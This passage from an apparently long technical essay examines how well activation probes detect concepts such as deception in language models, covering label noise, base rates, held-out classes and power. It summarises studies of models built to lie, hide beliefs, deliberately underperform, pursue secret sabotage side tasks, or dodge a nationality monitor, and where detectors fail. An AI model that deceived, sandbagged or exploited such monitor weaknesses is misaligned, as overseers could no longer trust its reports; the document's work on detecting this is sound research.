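For rare concepts, the accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the accuracy of F, the false positive rate. If F were 0.06 instead of 0.05, the estimate of 1.2% would fall to zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance when S and F are themselves estimates. If the auditor estimates S from 200 known positives and F from 200 known negatives, then runs the probe on 10,000 inputs, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About 98% of the variance comes from having only 200 known negatives.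 Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would require about 3,800 known negatives.

Edwards and colleagues' example has the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points because the estimate of the false positive rate came from only 32 women without HIV.

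The estimate also requires S and F to carry over from the validation data to the audited inputs, which an auditor can't assume for a new class. In the harmful-request study, a threshold set on XSTest missed most of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. Suppose the concept is present in 10% of inputs and the true sensitivity is 0.25, but the auditor assumes 0.9. With a false positive rate of 0.05, the probe flags 7% of the inputs, and the auditor estimates that the concept is present in 2.4% of them instead of 10%.

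### Wrong labels in the test set

All of this assumes correct labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, work out what wrong labels do to the AUC. Let a be the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and b the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. Draw one labelled positive and one labelled negative at random. There are four possibilities:

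| Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Probability | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) | AUC |
| wrong | wrong | ab | 1 − AUC |
| wrong | correct | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| correct | wrong | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |

In the last two rows, both examples really belong to the same group, so either is equally likely to score higher. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

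noisy AUC = (1 − a − b) · AUC + (a + b)/2.

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives a form that is easier to use:

noisy AUC − 1/2 = (1 − a − b)(AUC − 1/2).

Label noise therefore shrinks the AUC's distance from chance by the factor 1 − a − b, so even a perfect probe can't score above 1 − (a + b)/2. If a + b is less than 1, noise can't push a better-than-chance probe below 0.5. Random labelling errors therefore can't explain the reversed transfer in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* unless a + b was greater than 1 for its labels.

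#### The same error rate at a lower base rate

The shares a and b measure something different from the labellers' error rates. Suppose labellers give the wrong label to 2% of positives and 2% of negatives. In balanced data, a and b are both 0.02, and a true AUC of 0.95 is measured as 0.93.

Now let the base rate be 5%. Of 1,000 inputs, 50 are positive and 950 are negative. The labellers correctly mark 49 of the positives, but they also mark 19 of the negatives as positive. That makes 68 labelled positives, of which 19 are wrong, so a is 0.28. Only one of the 932 labelled negatives is wrong, so b is 0.001. The measured AUC is

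0.5 + 0.72 × 0.45 = 0.82.

At a base rate of 1%, two-thirds of the positive labels are wrong and the measured AUC is 0.65. Any labelling errors make the measured AUC and sensitivity depend on the base rate, although the true AUC doesn't. At a base rate of 5%, the probe with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would appear to detect only 66% of the positives, because it correctly classifies as negative most of the inputs that the labellers wrongly marked as positive.

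#### False one-way transfer

If A is balanced, 5% of B is positive, and every probe has a true AUC of 0.95 on both classes, then mislabelling 2% of the examples in each class lowers the measured AUC to 0.82 for transfer from A to B and 0.93 for transfer from B to A. Label noise can produce a similar gap even when the base rates are equal. If both classes are balanced and A's labels are perfect, mislabelling 15% of B's positives and 15% of its negatives also lowers the measured AUC from A to B to about 0.82.

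The target's own score helps to detect this, because B's own probe would also score 0.82 on B's labels. But the correction for class difficulty divides one Φ⁻¹ value by the other, which is safe only after correcting for label noise. Suppose B's true separation is 4 and the alignment is 0.6. The true AUCs on B are then 0.998 for B's own probe and 0.955 for A's probe. With a at 0.28, the measured values are 0.86 and 0.83, and the ratio becomes 0.88 instead of 0.6. The noise hides most of the difference between the directions because it caps both scores at about the same value.

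These formulas assume that, within each true class, the labellers' errors are unrelated to the activations. In practice, errors are often concentrated in the hard cases. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives bounds for the case where error rates vary with the input, under added assumptions about how they vary. Without such assumptions, noise can raise a score. If labellers mark a text as deceptive exactly when it contains "secretly", a probe that detects only that word will have a measured AUC of 1.

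### Wrong labels in the training set

Random errors in the training labels are less harmful to a difference-of-means probe. The labelled positives have the mean (1 − a)μ₊ + aμ₋, and the labelled negatives have the mean bμ₊ + (1 − b)μ₋. The difference is

(1 − a − b)(μ₊ − μ₋).

The errors shorten the difference between the means but don't turn it. With unlimited data, the probe would rank new examples exactly as before.

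The shorter difference is harder to estimate from limited data because of sampling noise. For example, with 4,096 dimensions, a true separation of 4 and 500 correctly labelled examples per group, the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.70 with the true one, and the AUC on correctly labelled test data is 0.98. If a and b are both 0.2, the cosine falls to 0.51 and the AUC to 0.93. Restoring the original cosine would take 1/(1 − a − b)², or about 2.8, times as many examples. Label noise in one class therefore lowers its scores in the transfer matrix both as a source and as a target. With plenty of training data, the target scores fall more.

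For other kinds of probe, Menon and colleagues prove that random label noise does not change the ideal ranking. A flexible enough method will find that ranking given enough data. In practice, logistic regression with thousands of weights can also fit the wrong labels, so regularisation matters more when the labels are noisy.

#### Errors that turn the direction

Labelling errors that depend on the input are more serious. Suppose the concept shifts activations by 4 standard deviations along one axis, and a suspicious-sounding word shifts them by 4 along a perpendicular axis. Half of the positives and half of the negatives contain the word, so with correct labels the word doesn't affect the difference between the means, which is (4, 0).

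Now suppose the labellers mark 20% of the negatives that contain the word as positive, and 20% of the positives that don't contain it as negative, so 10% of all labels are wrong. The difference between the means becomes (3.2, 0.8), which is 14 degrees away from the correct direction. If both rates are 50% instead, a quarter of all labels are wrong and the difference is (2, 2), so the probe gives the word as much weight as the concept. Random errors in a quarter of the labels would have given (2, 0).

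More training data only makes the probe's estimate of the wrong direction more precise. Held-out data from the same labellers won't reveal the problem either, because a probe that relies on the word also scores well on their labels. Testing the probe on a class where the word is absent, or one that different people labelled, may reveal the problem through a lower AUC.

Resampling can show how much a probe's direction varies because of sampling noise. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) had only 32 pairs of examples for each moral category. It resampled the pairs 200 times with replacement, retrained the probe each time, and counted the direction as stable if the average cosine with the original direction was above 0.8. This is a sensible check on small datasets, but every resample has the same systematic labelling errors, so a stable direction can still be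 wrong.

### Confirmed positives in an unlabelled pool

Auditors often have a few confirmed positives and a large pool of unchecked inputs. The simplest approach is to treat the whole pool as negative. In the noisy-AUC formula, a is then 0 and b is the pool's base rate. If 5% of the pool is positive, a true AUC of 0.95 is measured as 0.93. Treating unchecked inputs as negative therefore does much less harm than false positives among a few labelled positives, at least while the concept is rare.

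Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show how to recover probabilities from such data. Suppose every positive has the same chance c of having a label, whatever its other features. Then for any input x,

P(labelled | x) = c · P(positive | x).

One can train an ordinary classifier to distinguish labelled from unlabelled inputs, then divide its probabilities by c, the share of positives that are labelled, to get the probability that each input is positive. The classifier's average output over held-out labelled positives is an estimate of c. These inputs are certainly positive, so an accurate classifier should output about c for each of them. The base rate is the share of inputs that are labelled, divided by c.

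Elkan and Noto simulated 500 positives, 20% of them labelled, and 1,000 negatives. They estimated c, the fraction of positives that are labelled, as 0.193 from just 20 labelled examples. Their approach also did better than the leading earlier method on protein records, where an earlier manual check had found 348 positives among 4,906 unlabelled records.

The base rate calculation works only if the labelled positives come from the same sample as the rest. An auditor who adds known lies from another dataset can still train a probe to rank examples this way but can't estimate how common lies are in the pool.

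The main weakness in an audit is the assumption that c is constant, because reviewers find obvious cases more easily than subtle ones. Suppose blatant and subtle lies are equally common, and reviewers catch half of the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones. If the classifier can distinguish the two kinds, the estimate of c will be about 0.5, although reviewers have caught only a quarter of all lies. The estimated base rate will then be about half the true one, and the probe will have learned to detect blatant lies.

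*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing remedies either estimate each positive's chance of being labelled or make restrictive assumptions about how labelling works. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) estimates a labelling probability for each input. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.15 to these estimates usually reduced performance, though only slightly on several datasets. Reviewers who consistently miss subtle lies would introduce errors that all go in the same direction, which are harder to handle than random ones.

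### Experiments on noisy and unbalanced data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes under these conditions on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, mainly using the model Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands, many of which people can interpret. The researchers hoped that probes built on these features would perform better with poor data than probes on the raw activations.

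In the imbalance experiments, the share of positives ranged from 5% to 95% and was the same in training and testing. In the noise experiments, between 0 and 50% of the training labels were flipped at random, and the test labels were left unchanged. On average across the datasets, the sparse features gave no meaningful improvement at any level of imbalance or noise.

In their other experiments, they picked the best method for each dataset by its validation score. In the noise experiments the validation labels were noisy too, so they fixed one method of each kind in advance, and auditors with noisy validation labels should do the same. Purely random noise preserves the true ordering of methods on average, as Menon and colleagues' formula implies, but it shrinks the differences between them, so the wrong method can easily score highest on a small validation set.

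Random flips are the mildest kind of label noise, and the same study includes a more realistic case. CoLA is an established dataset of sentences that linguists labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that when their probes marked a sentence as ungrammatical but the label said otherwise, the sentence often looked ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences and took the majority vote as correct. By this standard, 25% of the labels were wrong. When CoLA's creators had people check the labels, they disagreed with 13%. If the errors were random and balanced, a perfect probe would score 0.75 on the original labels by the first figure and 0.87 by the second.

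A logistic-regression probe trained on the original labels learned their errors too, and agreed with the majority vote about as often as the labels themselves did. A probe using a single sparse feature was about equally accurate overall but did considerably better on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned. That suggests the errors in CoLA follow a pattern that a flexible probe can learn. However, the vote also comes from language models, whose judgments of grammar may share errors with the activations of another language model, so the 25% is uncertain.

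### Labelling deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that for strategic deception, there are currently no examples that anyone can label with enough confidence. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a response qualifies depends on what the model believes and intends, and people often can't tell this from the text alone. Grammar labels are easier to check because people can at least reread the sentence.

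Strategy can be hard to distinguish from reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications by training on data biased against certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model described applicants from those countries more critically. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or only acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Distinguishing these explanations takes experiments that vary what the model believes about the monitor.

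Roleplay is another source of doubtful labels. One prompt in the MASK dataset casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK's rules would count this as dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, all except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than real users' prompts. They acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted suspicion. But when asked only what job the writer of a MASK prompt had, Gemini 2.5 Pro also often answered that the writer was an AI safety researcher.

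A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case a false statement may be sincere. When Gemini was told in the system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, but after the MASK prompts, a request to stop roleplaying almost always got it to give its real identity. Asking Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, which suggests that it was not simply obeying the system prompt. Labelling its claim to be Qwen as a lie would therefore be doubtful.

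Sometimes the label depends on how much of the response the labeller reads. An early version of a dataset called Harm Pressure contained a question about viruses, a statement that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to answer with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. The wrong letter alone looks like deception, but a model that intended to deceive would be unlikely to add the explanation.

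#### Why the usual correction is not enough

Suppose half of the examples labelled as deceptive are actually roleplay, and none of the honest ones is mislabelled. Then a is 0.5, and if the errors were random, a perfect detector of strategic deception would score 0.75. But the errors aren't random, because fictional framing probably has its own effect on the activations. A probe that responds to both roleplay and deception could score 1 on the same labels, even though it is a worse detector of strategic deception. Transfer between this dataset and a second one with real deception and no roleplay would then be poor, or would work in only one direction. Relabelling doesn't help unless reviewers have some independent way to tell roleplay from deception.

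Auditors can get firmer labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When the model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is usually unambiguous, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But when the model deceives without writing down its intention, the response is labelled "honest". In effect, the auditor has some confirmed cases of deception and an unlabelled pool, and the confirmed cases are far from a random sample of all deception. A probe trained on these labels may learn to detect written statements of intent, which anyone could find by reading the text.

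Smith and colleagues find similar limits in the other options. Detecting statements that the model believes to be false doesn't require establishing its intent, but does require establishing what it believes. Fine-tuning a model to hold a chosen belief creates a useful test case, though researchers still have to verify that the model holds it. Studying spontaneous behaviour makes the scenarios more realistic, but the behaviour then has more possible explanations.

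A probe trained on roleplay might still detect strategic deception well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that nobody can currently test it. Their examples come largely from Google's models and from conversations, and they suggest that models which take actions may be easier to label, since an action can contradict the model's statements. For now, a transfer score between two deception datasets reflects how well their labelling rules agree as much as how well their activations do.

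### Rechecking a transfer matrix

Relabelling should come first. The auditor draws a random sample of labelled positives and a separate one of labelled negatives from each class, and has reviewers label them again without seeing the old labels or the probe's scores. The shares they overturn are estimates of a and b. Cases the reviewers can't decide should stay undecided, a rule *PRISM* follows by not counting a missing label as a negative. The corrected score is

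AUC = 1/2 + (noisy AUC − 1/2) / (1 − a − b).

For the class with a base rate of 5% and a 2% labelling error, reviewers would overturn about 56 of 200 labelled positives. Correcting for these errors raises a measured AUC of 0.82 to 0.95. Sampling error in the estimated share of wrong positives alone makes the corrected AUC uncertain by about ±0.02. A corrected AUC well above 1 would suggest that the labelling errors are not random.

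When positives are rare, it is better to relabel every labelled positive than to rely on the formula. In the example with 1,000 inputs, only 68 are labelled positive, and removing the 19 wrong ones would bring the measured AUC back to 0.95. The one positive left among the negatives has little effect on the AUC.

After relabelling, the auditor should equalise the base rates by using the same numbers of positives and negatives in every class, for both training and testing. The order matters because discarding negatives doesn't correct the labelled positives. If 28% of the positives are mislabelled, 28% are still mislabelled in a balanced sample, and the AUC is still 0.82. Repeating the random selection and averaging the scores uses more of the data.

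The last step is to retrain every probe on the corrected labels and recompute the whole matrix, including the diagonal. If correcting the labels changes a probe's direction more than resampling alone would, the old errors probably depended on the input. The auditor should divide each transfer score's Φ⁻¹ value by that of the target's own probe only after recomputing the matrix. Any remaining asymmetry may have a genuine cause, such as a keyword or one category containing the other, and the auditor can test for each.

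## Searching for a concept without labelled examples

Relabelling and retraining require labels. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden goal, or that it lies in a way nobody has documented, may have no confirmed examples. They can write artificial examples, or train a probe on related, labelled classes and estimate how well it would detect a new class.

### Writing the missing examples

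If the auditor can define the concept, a language model can write examples of it. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each template, a sentence from an old book, one instance of GPT-4o wrote a text that expressed the concept and another wrote a text that did not, both imitating the template's structure. They refined the instructions of a GPT-4o classifier until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 hand-labelled examples, then used it to check every text. They kept only the pairs in which the classifier gave the two texts opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

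Probes trained on these texts detected all four concepts well above chance at every layer of Llama-3-8B after the input embeddings. Both texts in a pair follow one template, so the label is hard to predict from sentence structure, but it may still be predictable from vocabulary. In a published pair for ambition, the positive text describes someone aiming for a million followers, and the negative text describes someone who needs followers to see something. Comparing the probes with a classifier trained only on the words would help show how much of their accuracy vocabulary could explain.

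These probes also detect a subject in the text that the model reads. A probe trained on stories about envy doesn't show whether the model is envious, and one trained on invented stories about liars may only recognise such stories. To find out whether the model itself is lying, an auditor is better off training on cases where a model did lie, even if those cases belong to other classes.

### Holding out one class at a time

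Suppose the auditor has labelled examples of k related classes, such as lies told on instruction, under pressure and in games. The auditor leaves one class out, trains a probe on the other k − 1, and measures the probe's sensitivity on the omitted class. Repeating this for each class gives k estimates of the method's sensitivity to a class absent from the training data. The auditor has to choose the layer and regularisation penalty using only the training classes.

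The auditor has no positive examples of the new class, so they set the threshold on harmless data. A common choice is the score that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. Small mistakes at this step can greatly change the measured detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in 2025 that their probe caught 96% of deceptive responses in a roleplaying dataset at a false positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the probe's released code had set the threshold on individual token scores pooled across all responses, although the probe judges each response by its average token score. With a threshold set on the averages, the probe caught 73.2%.

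The auditor then trains a final probe on all k classes and runs it on the target model. The inputs it flags are leads to investigate, and most will be false alarms if the concept is rare. If the probe flags inputs no more often than it does on harmless data, the sensitivities measured on the held-out classes give some idea of how easily it could have missed the concept.

### The worst class and the average

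Imagine a probe with a sensitivity of 0.95 on seven held-out classes and 0.25 on the eighth. The average is 0.86, although no class has a sensitivity close to that. An audit usually concerns one particular concept, and if that concept resembles the eighth class, the probe will miss three-quarters of the cases. The average also depends on which classes happen to have labels. Eight more easy classes would raise it to 0.91 without making the difficult one any easier to detect. (The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so it is worth collecting extra examples of the worst class before relying on its score.)

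A probe can score much lower on a hard, held-out category than on easier prompts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tested a harm probe carried over from another model. Its AUC was 1.00 on easier prompts but 0.75 on the hardest category of XSTest, which was held out entirely. The target model's own probe scored 0.78 on that category. The carried-over probe still beat a control with shuffled categories in all 16 folds, so the probes had learned something about harm that extends to new categories.

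An AUC of 0.78 may sound acceptable, but it implies a low sensitivity at a strict threshold. If the scores in both groups are Gaussian with the same spread, the sensitivity at a false positive rate F is

S = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUC) + Φ⁻¹(F)).

With F at 1%, an AUC of 0.98 gives a sensitivity of 72%, and an AUC of 0.78 gives 11%.

Deception probes vary in a similar way. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared probes for 16 types of deception on artificial datasets covering every type. The probe for a given type was among the best three on that type in 8 of the 16 cases, against 3 expected by chance, and it beat a general baseline probe in 12. Some probes were nearly perfect on their own type, with AUCs of 0.999 for evasion and 0.993 for hoaxes. On existing evaluation datasets, the researchers used half of the data to pick the best of the 16 probes. That probe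 was also the best on the other half in 45% of splits, against 6% expected by chance.

Specialised probes can therefore help an auditor who knows what type of deception to expect. But picking the best probe for a dataset requires labels from that dataset, and the choice was least stable on datasets where the probes performed badly. Without labels, the auditor could pick a probe that ranks examples of the new class below non-examples, as happened between two deception datasets in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*.

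### The chance of a new worst class

The held-out scores also lead to a simple probability. Classes are exchangeable if every ordering of their scores is equally likely before anyone measures them. If the new class is exchangeable with the k known ones, each of the k + 1 classes has the same chance of scoring lowest. The new class then scores below all the known ones with probability

1/(k + 1).

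With eight known classes, the chance that the new class scores below all of them is one in nine, or 11%. The chance that it scores below the second-lowest known class is two in nine. Reducing the first chance to 5% would take 19 known classes.

The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, provided there are no ties. It is slightly approximate, because each held-out score comes from a probe trained on k − 1 classes, while the final probe is trained on k. It also puts no limit on how far the new class might fall below the others. If the worst known class has a sensitivity of 0.6, the new class's sensitivity could be 0.55 or zero.

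Exchangeability is hard to defend for a concept that nobody has sampled. The known classes have labels because someone noticed the behaviour, produced it on demand and showed what it was. Whatever kept a class out of the datasets may also prevent the probe from detecting it. Cooney and colleagues point out that verifying what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method can already detect.

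The known classes may also resemble one another too closely. If four of the eight were constructed one way and four another, and the new class arises in a third way, it may be fairer to compare three methods than nine classes. The new one then has a one in three chance of being the worst. Training can add to the problem. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector catches it lying, the remaining lies will tend to be ones the detector misses.

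### Planting the concept in a copy of the model

A positive control tests whether the whole procedure can find something like the suspected concept in a model like the target. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the target to have such a concept, then audits the copy the same way as the target. The auditor must not use the copy to choose the layer or the threshold, since the real search has no known example of the concept to use for those choices. If the probe misses the planted concept, finding nothing in the target is only weak evidence that the suspected concept is absent.

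A probing method's success on another model is weak evidence that it will work on the model being audited. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe separately on each of more than 30 models, its balanced accuracy on the same kind of prompted lies ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

The test model must also actually have the planted concept. A model meant to be lying may instead sincerely believe what it says, or say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In one family, a model trained to secretly know that the user is female assumed the user was male in 23% of relevant tasks.

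They therefore built 13 test models of their own, covering seven hidden behaviours on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. For example, one model invents citations about AI safety, and another deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt describing it, collected a model's responses with that prompt, and had a second model edit them lightly. They then fine-tuned the original model on the edited responses without the prompt. The resulting models reason openly about the behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers.

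Training had included the chain of thought, so the models might have written its contents out of habit. To check this, the researchers set tasks in which the belief mattered but did not come up directly, such as translating into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a secret belief about gender used it in 60% of these tasks when built on the older base model and 78% when built on the newer one. On 94% of new maths problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. The audit questions also covered things the models were not hiding, such as whether they knew the user's age, so a probe that flags every denial would fail on those questions.

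A probe is easy to run, but relying on it takes all this work. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that deception probes move the work of understanding a model from applying the tool to validating it, rather than eliminating that work.

### From sleeper agents to verified liars

The best-known early success with planted behaviour is *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They studied sleeper agents, models that behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. They trained the probes on answers to generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without any examples of the harmful behaviour. The probes still predicted that behaviour with AUCs above 0.99. The paper left open whether deception that nobody had planted would be as easy to detect.

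Later tests used more varied forms of dishonesty. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers compared methods in five settings without using labels from those settings. Some of the models were deployed versions of Claude, including one that gave wrong answers when a question suggested the user meant harm. The researchers had fine-tuned others to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like Apollo's did poorly on one of the Claude models in this study. This result comes from only one model, so it doesn't show whether the probes did poorly because the model is more capable or because of something else about it.

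Cooney and colleagues therefore tested 31 openly available models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They asked trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, then added one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lies. They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe learns from true and false facts under honest and deceptive instructions, and averages its score over the response.
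- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when someone asks whether it has just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie.
- The judge is another language model, which reads the whole response, including the chain of thought.

On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On the 13 fine-tuned models, every detector except the judge did much worse, although the researchers had retrained the detectors on each model. The table gives the study's median scores.

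| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The true loss may be larger for the Did-You-Lie probe. In the study's results for individual models, it scored 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies in the two base models that the researchers used to make the 13 models.

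Part of the loss comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set on harmless data. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, the best possible threshold gives a balanced accuracy of Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC)/√2), or 0.68 for an AUC of 0.75. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to this limit. The Apollo probe ranked the trained lies equally well, but its threshold gave a balanced accuracy barely better than chance. A better threshold would have recovered much of that loss, but finding one requires examples of the new class.

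The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the researchers had included only responses whose chain of thought revealed the belief, so they had selected cases that a reader of the chain of thought could detect.

A probe can fail on a lie because the lie is of a new kind or because it has a new origin, such as fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Cooney and colleagues ran an extra experiment that helps to separate these causes. Instead of fine-tuning a model to hide its belief about the user's gender, they gave the base model the same instructions in a system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were still near chance in balanced accuracy, with AUCs of at most 0.70, so they could not handle this kind of lie even when it was prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning itself probably caused its losses. This comparison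 covers only one behaviour and one base model, but more studies should make it, because "failed on an unseen concept" could describe either problem.

### A larger training set

The most favourable results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. In most of the transcripts, the false statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so it can be labelled without knowing what a particular model believes. About three-quarters of the transcripts adapt existing datasets by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The researchers trained both linear probes and larger probes that combine many tokens and layers.

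The probes were tested on agents with a secret instruction to pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. On BashArena, one of the two collections of tasks, one of the larger probes had AUCs of 0.980, 0.972 and 0.991 on three agents. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 73%, 66% and 92% of the steps taken after the sabotage began. From these AUCs, the Gaussian formula would give 72%, 65% and 85%.

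An auditor searching for an unseen concept would probably do worse, because of how Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained these figures. They set the thresholds on the honest steps of the test itself. On BashArena, they also asked the agent after each step whether it had acted towards a hidden side task, because broader questions caused too many false alarms in long episodes. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't ask such a specific question.

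These agents were also following instructions, whereas two other tests involved trained behaviour. Several models from Chinese developers make false statements about politically sensitive topics as a result of commercial training rather than an experiment. On 90 questions about such topics, all four kinds of probe separated false answers from true ones with AUCs of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. The test left out answers that the judging model did not classify as clearly true or clearly false, so it doesn't cover subtler distortions.

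The other test used seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and an eighth built for the study. On five of the eight models, the largest kind of probe distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. Its median AUC across all eight was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe in the earlier study, though the two studies selected their examples differently.

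A much simpler method, which used no probe, did just as well. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, and had a median AUC of 0.913. The size of the training set therefore can't be the whole reason for the better results. How Hollinsworth and colleagues questioned the models and chose the examples may also matter.

The researchers argue that the failure on the maths model doesn't show a flaw in the probe, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which is good evidence that context matters. But almost any missed lie could be excused by doubting that the model believed otherwise, and the researchers had kept only denials that a monitor judged to be lies from the model's chain of thought. The probe read the transcript without that reasoning,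 which may be why the belief was missing.

Generic probes catch some behaviour outside their training data, including behaviour that comes from fine-tuning. The political falsehoods are the strongest example, since nobody designed them to be detectable. But good results on prompted lies overstate how well probes detect lies learned in fine-tuning. Probes trained on the same data reached AUCs near 0.98 for instructed sabotage and 0.81 to 0.83 for the secret beliefs about gender, although the models also differed in size. Leaving out one class at a time can't reveal this drop if every class consists of prompted behaviour, so at least one held-out class should come from fine-tuning.

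### Harm, self-assessment and personas

An auditor who asks a model about itself also relies on the model to recognise its own behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this on models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broadly harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six such datasets. After training on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice, the models said they resembled a misaligned AI system in 96% to 100% of trials. After training on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice, they always chose the description of an aligned system. Yet these last three models gave at least one harmful response in ten attempts on 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively.

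In a preliminary analysis of activations, linear classifiers could detect both harmful behaviour and self-assessment, but the two directions were nearly at right angles within every model. An auditor could therefore learn almost nothing about one from a probe trained on the other, even though "misalignment" could describe both. Each kind of classifier also worked well on fine-tuned models other than the one it was trained on, so a harm probe from one training domain could detect harm that arises from another. However, all the models came from the same base model, and a direction they share might not appear in an unrelated model.

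What a model treats as true may also depend on its persona. The eighth model in the FAR.AI study steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company, but only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers (AUC 0.997) and 2% of its denials to free-tier users (AUC 0.75). Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal.

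*When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses truth probes to study whether a model's internal representation of truth changes along with its answers when it plays a persona. For example, a model playing Aristotle may deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. According to their post about the study, they compare pairs of false statements on the same topic, one that the historical figure would have believed and one that he would not. A probe that tracks present-day truth should score both as false, while a probe that tracks the persona's beliefs should score the believed statement as more true and would therefore miss falsehoods that the persona sincerely believes.

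Other evidence on personas is mixed. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona, so a probe trained on the default assistant may do worse on others. But in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a probe trained on the assistant's choices between tasks also predicted the choices of very different personas. Some concepts may be more widely shared between personas than others, and an auditor can't tell in advance how widely an unseen concept is shared. The positive control should therefore include a concept that appears under only one persona, and the auditor should search for it without being told which persona that is.

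## Working out how much a negative result rules out

To interpret an audit that found nothing, an auditor needs to know the audit's power, the probability that it would detect the concept if the concept were present at a given level. Auditors can calculate power in advance, and they can conclude very little from a negative result until someone has calculated it.

### One model with three scores

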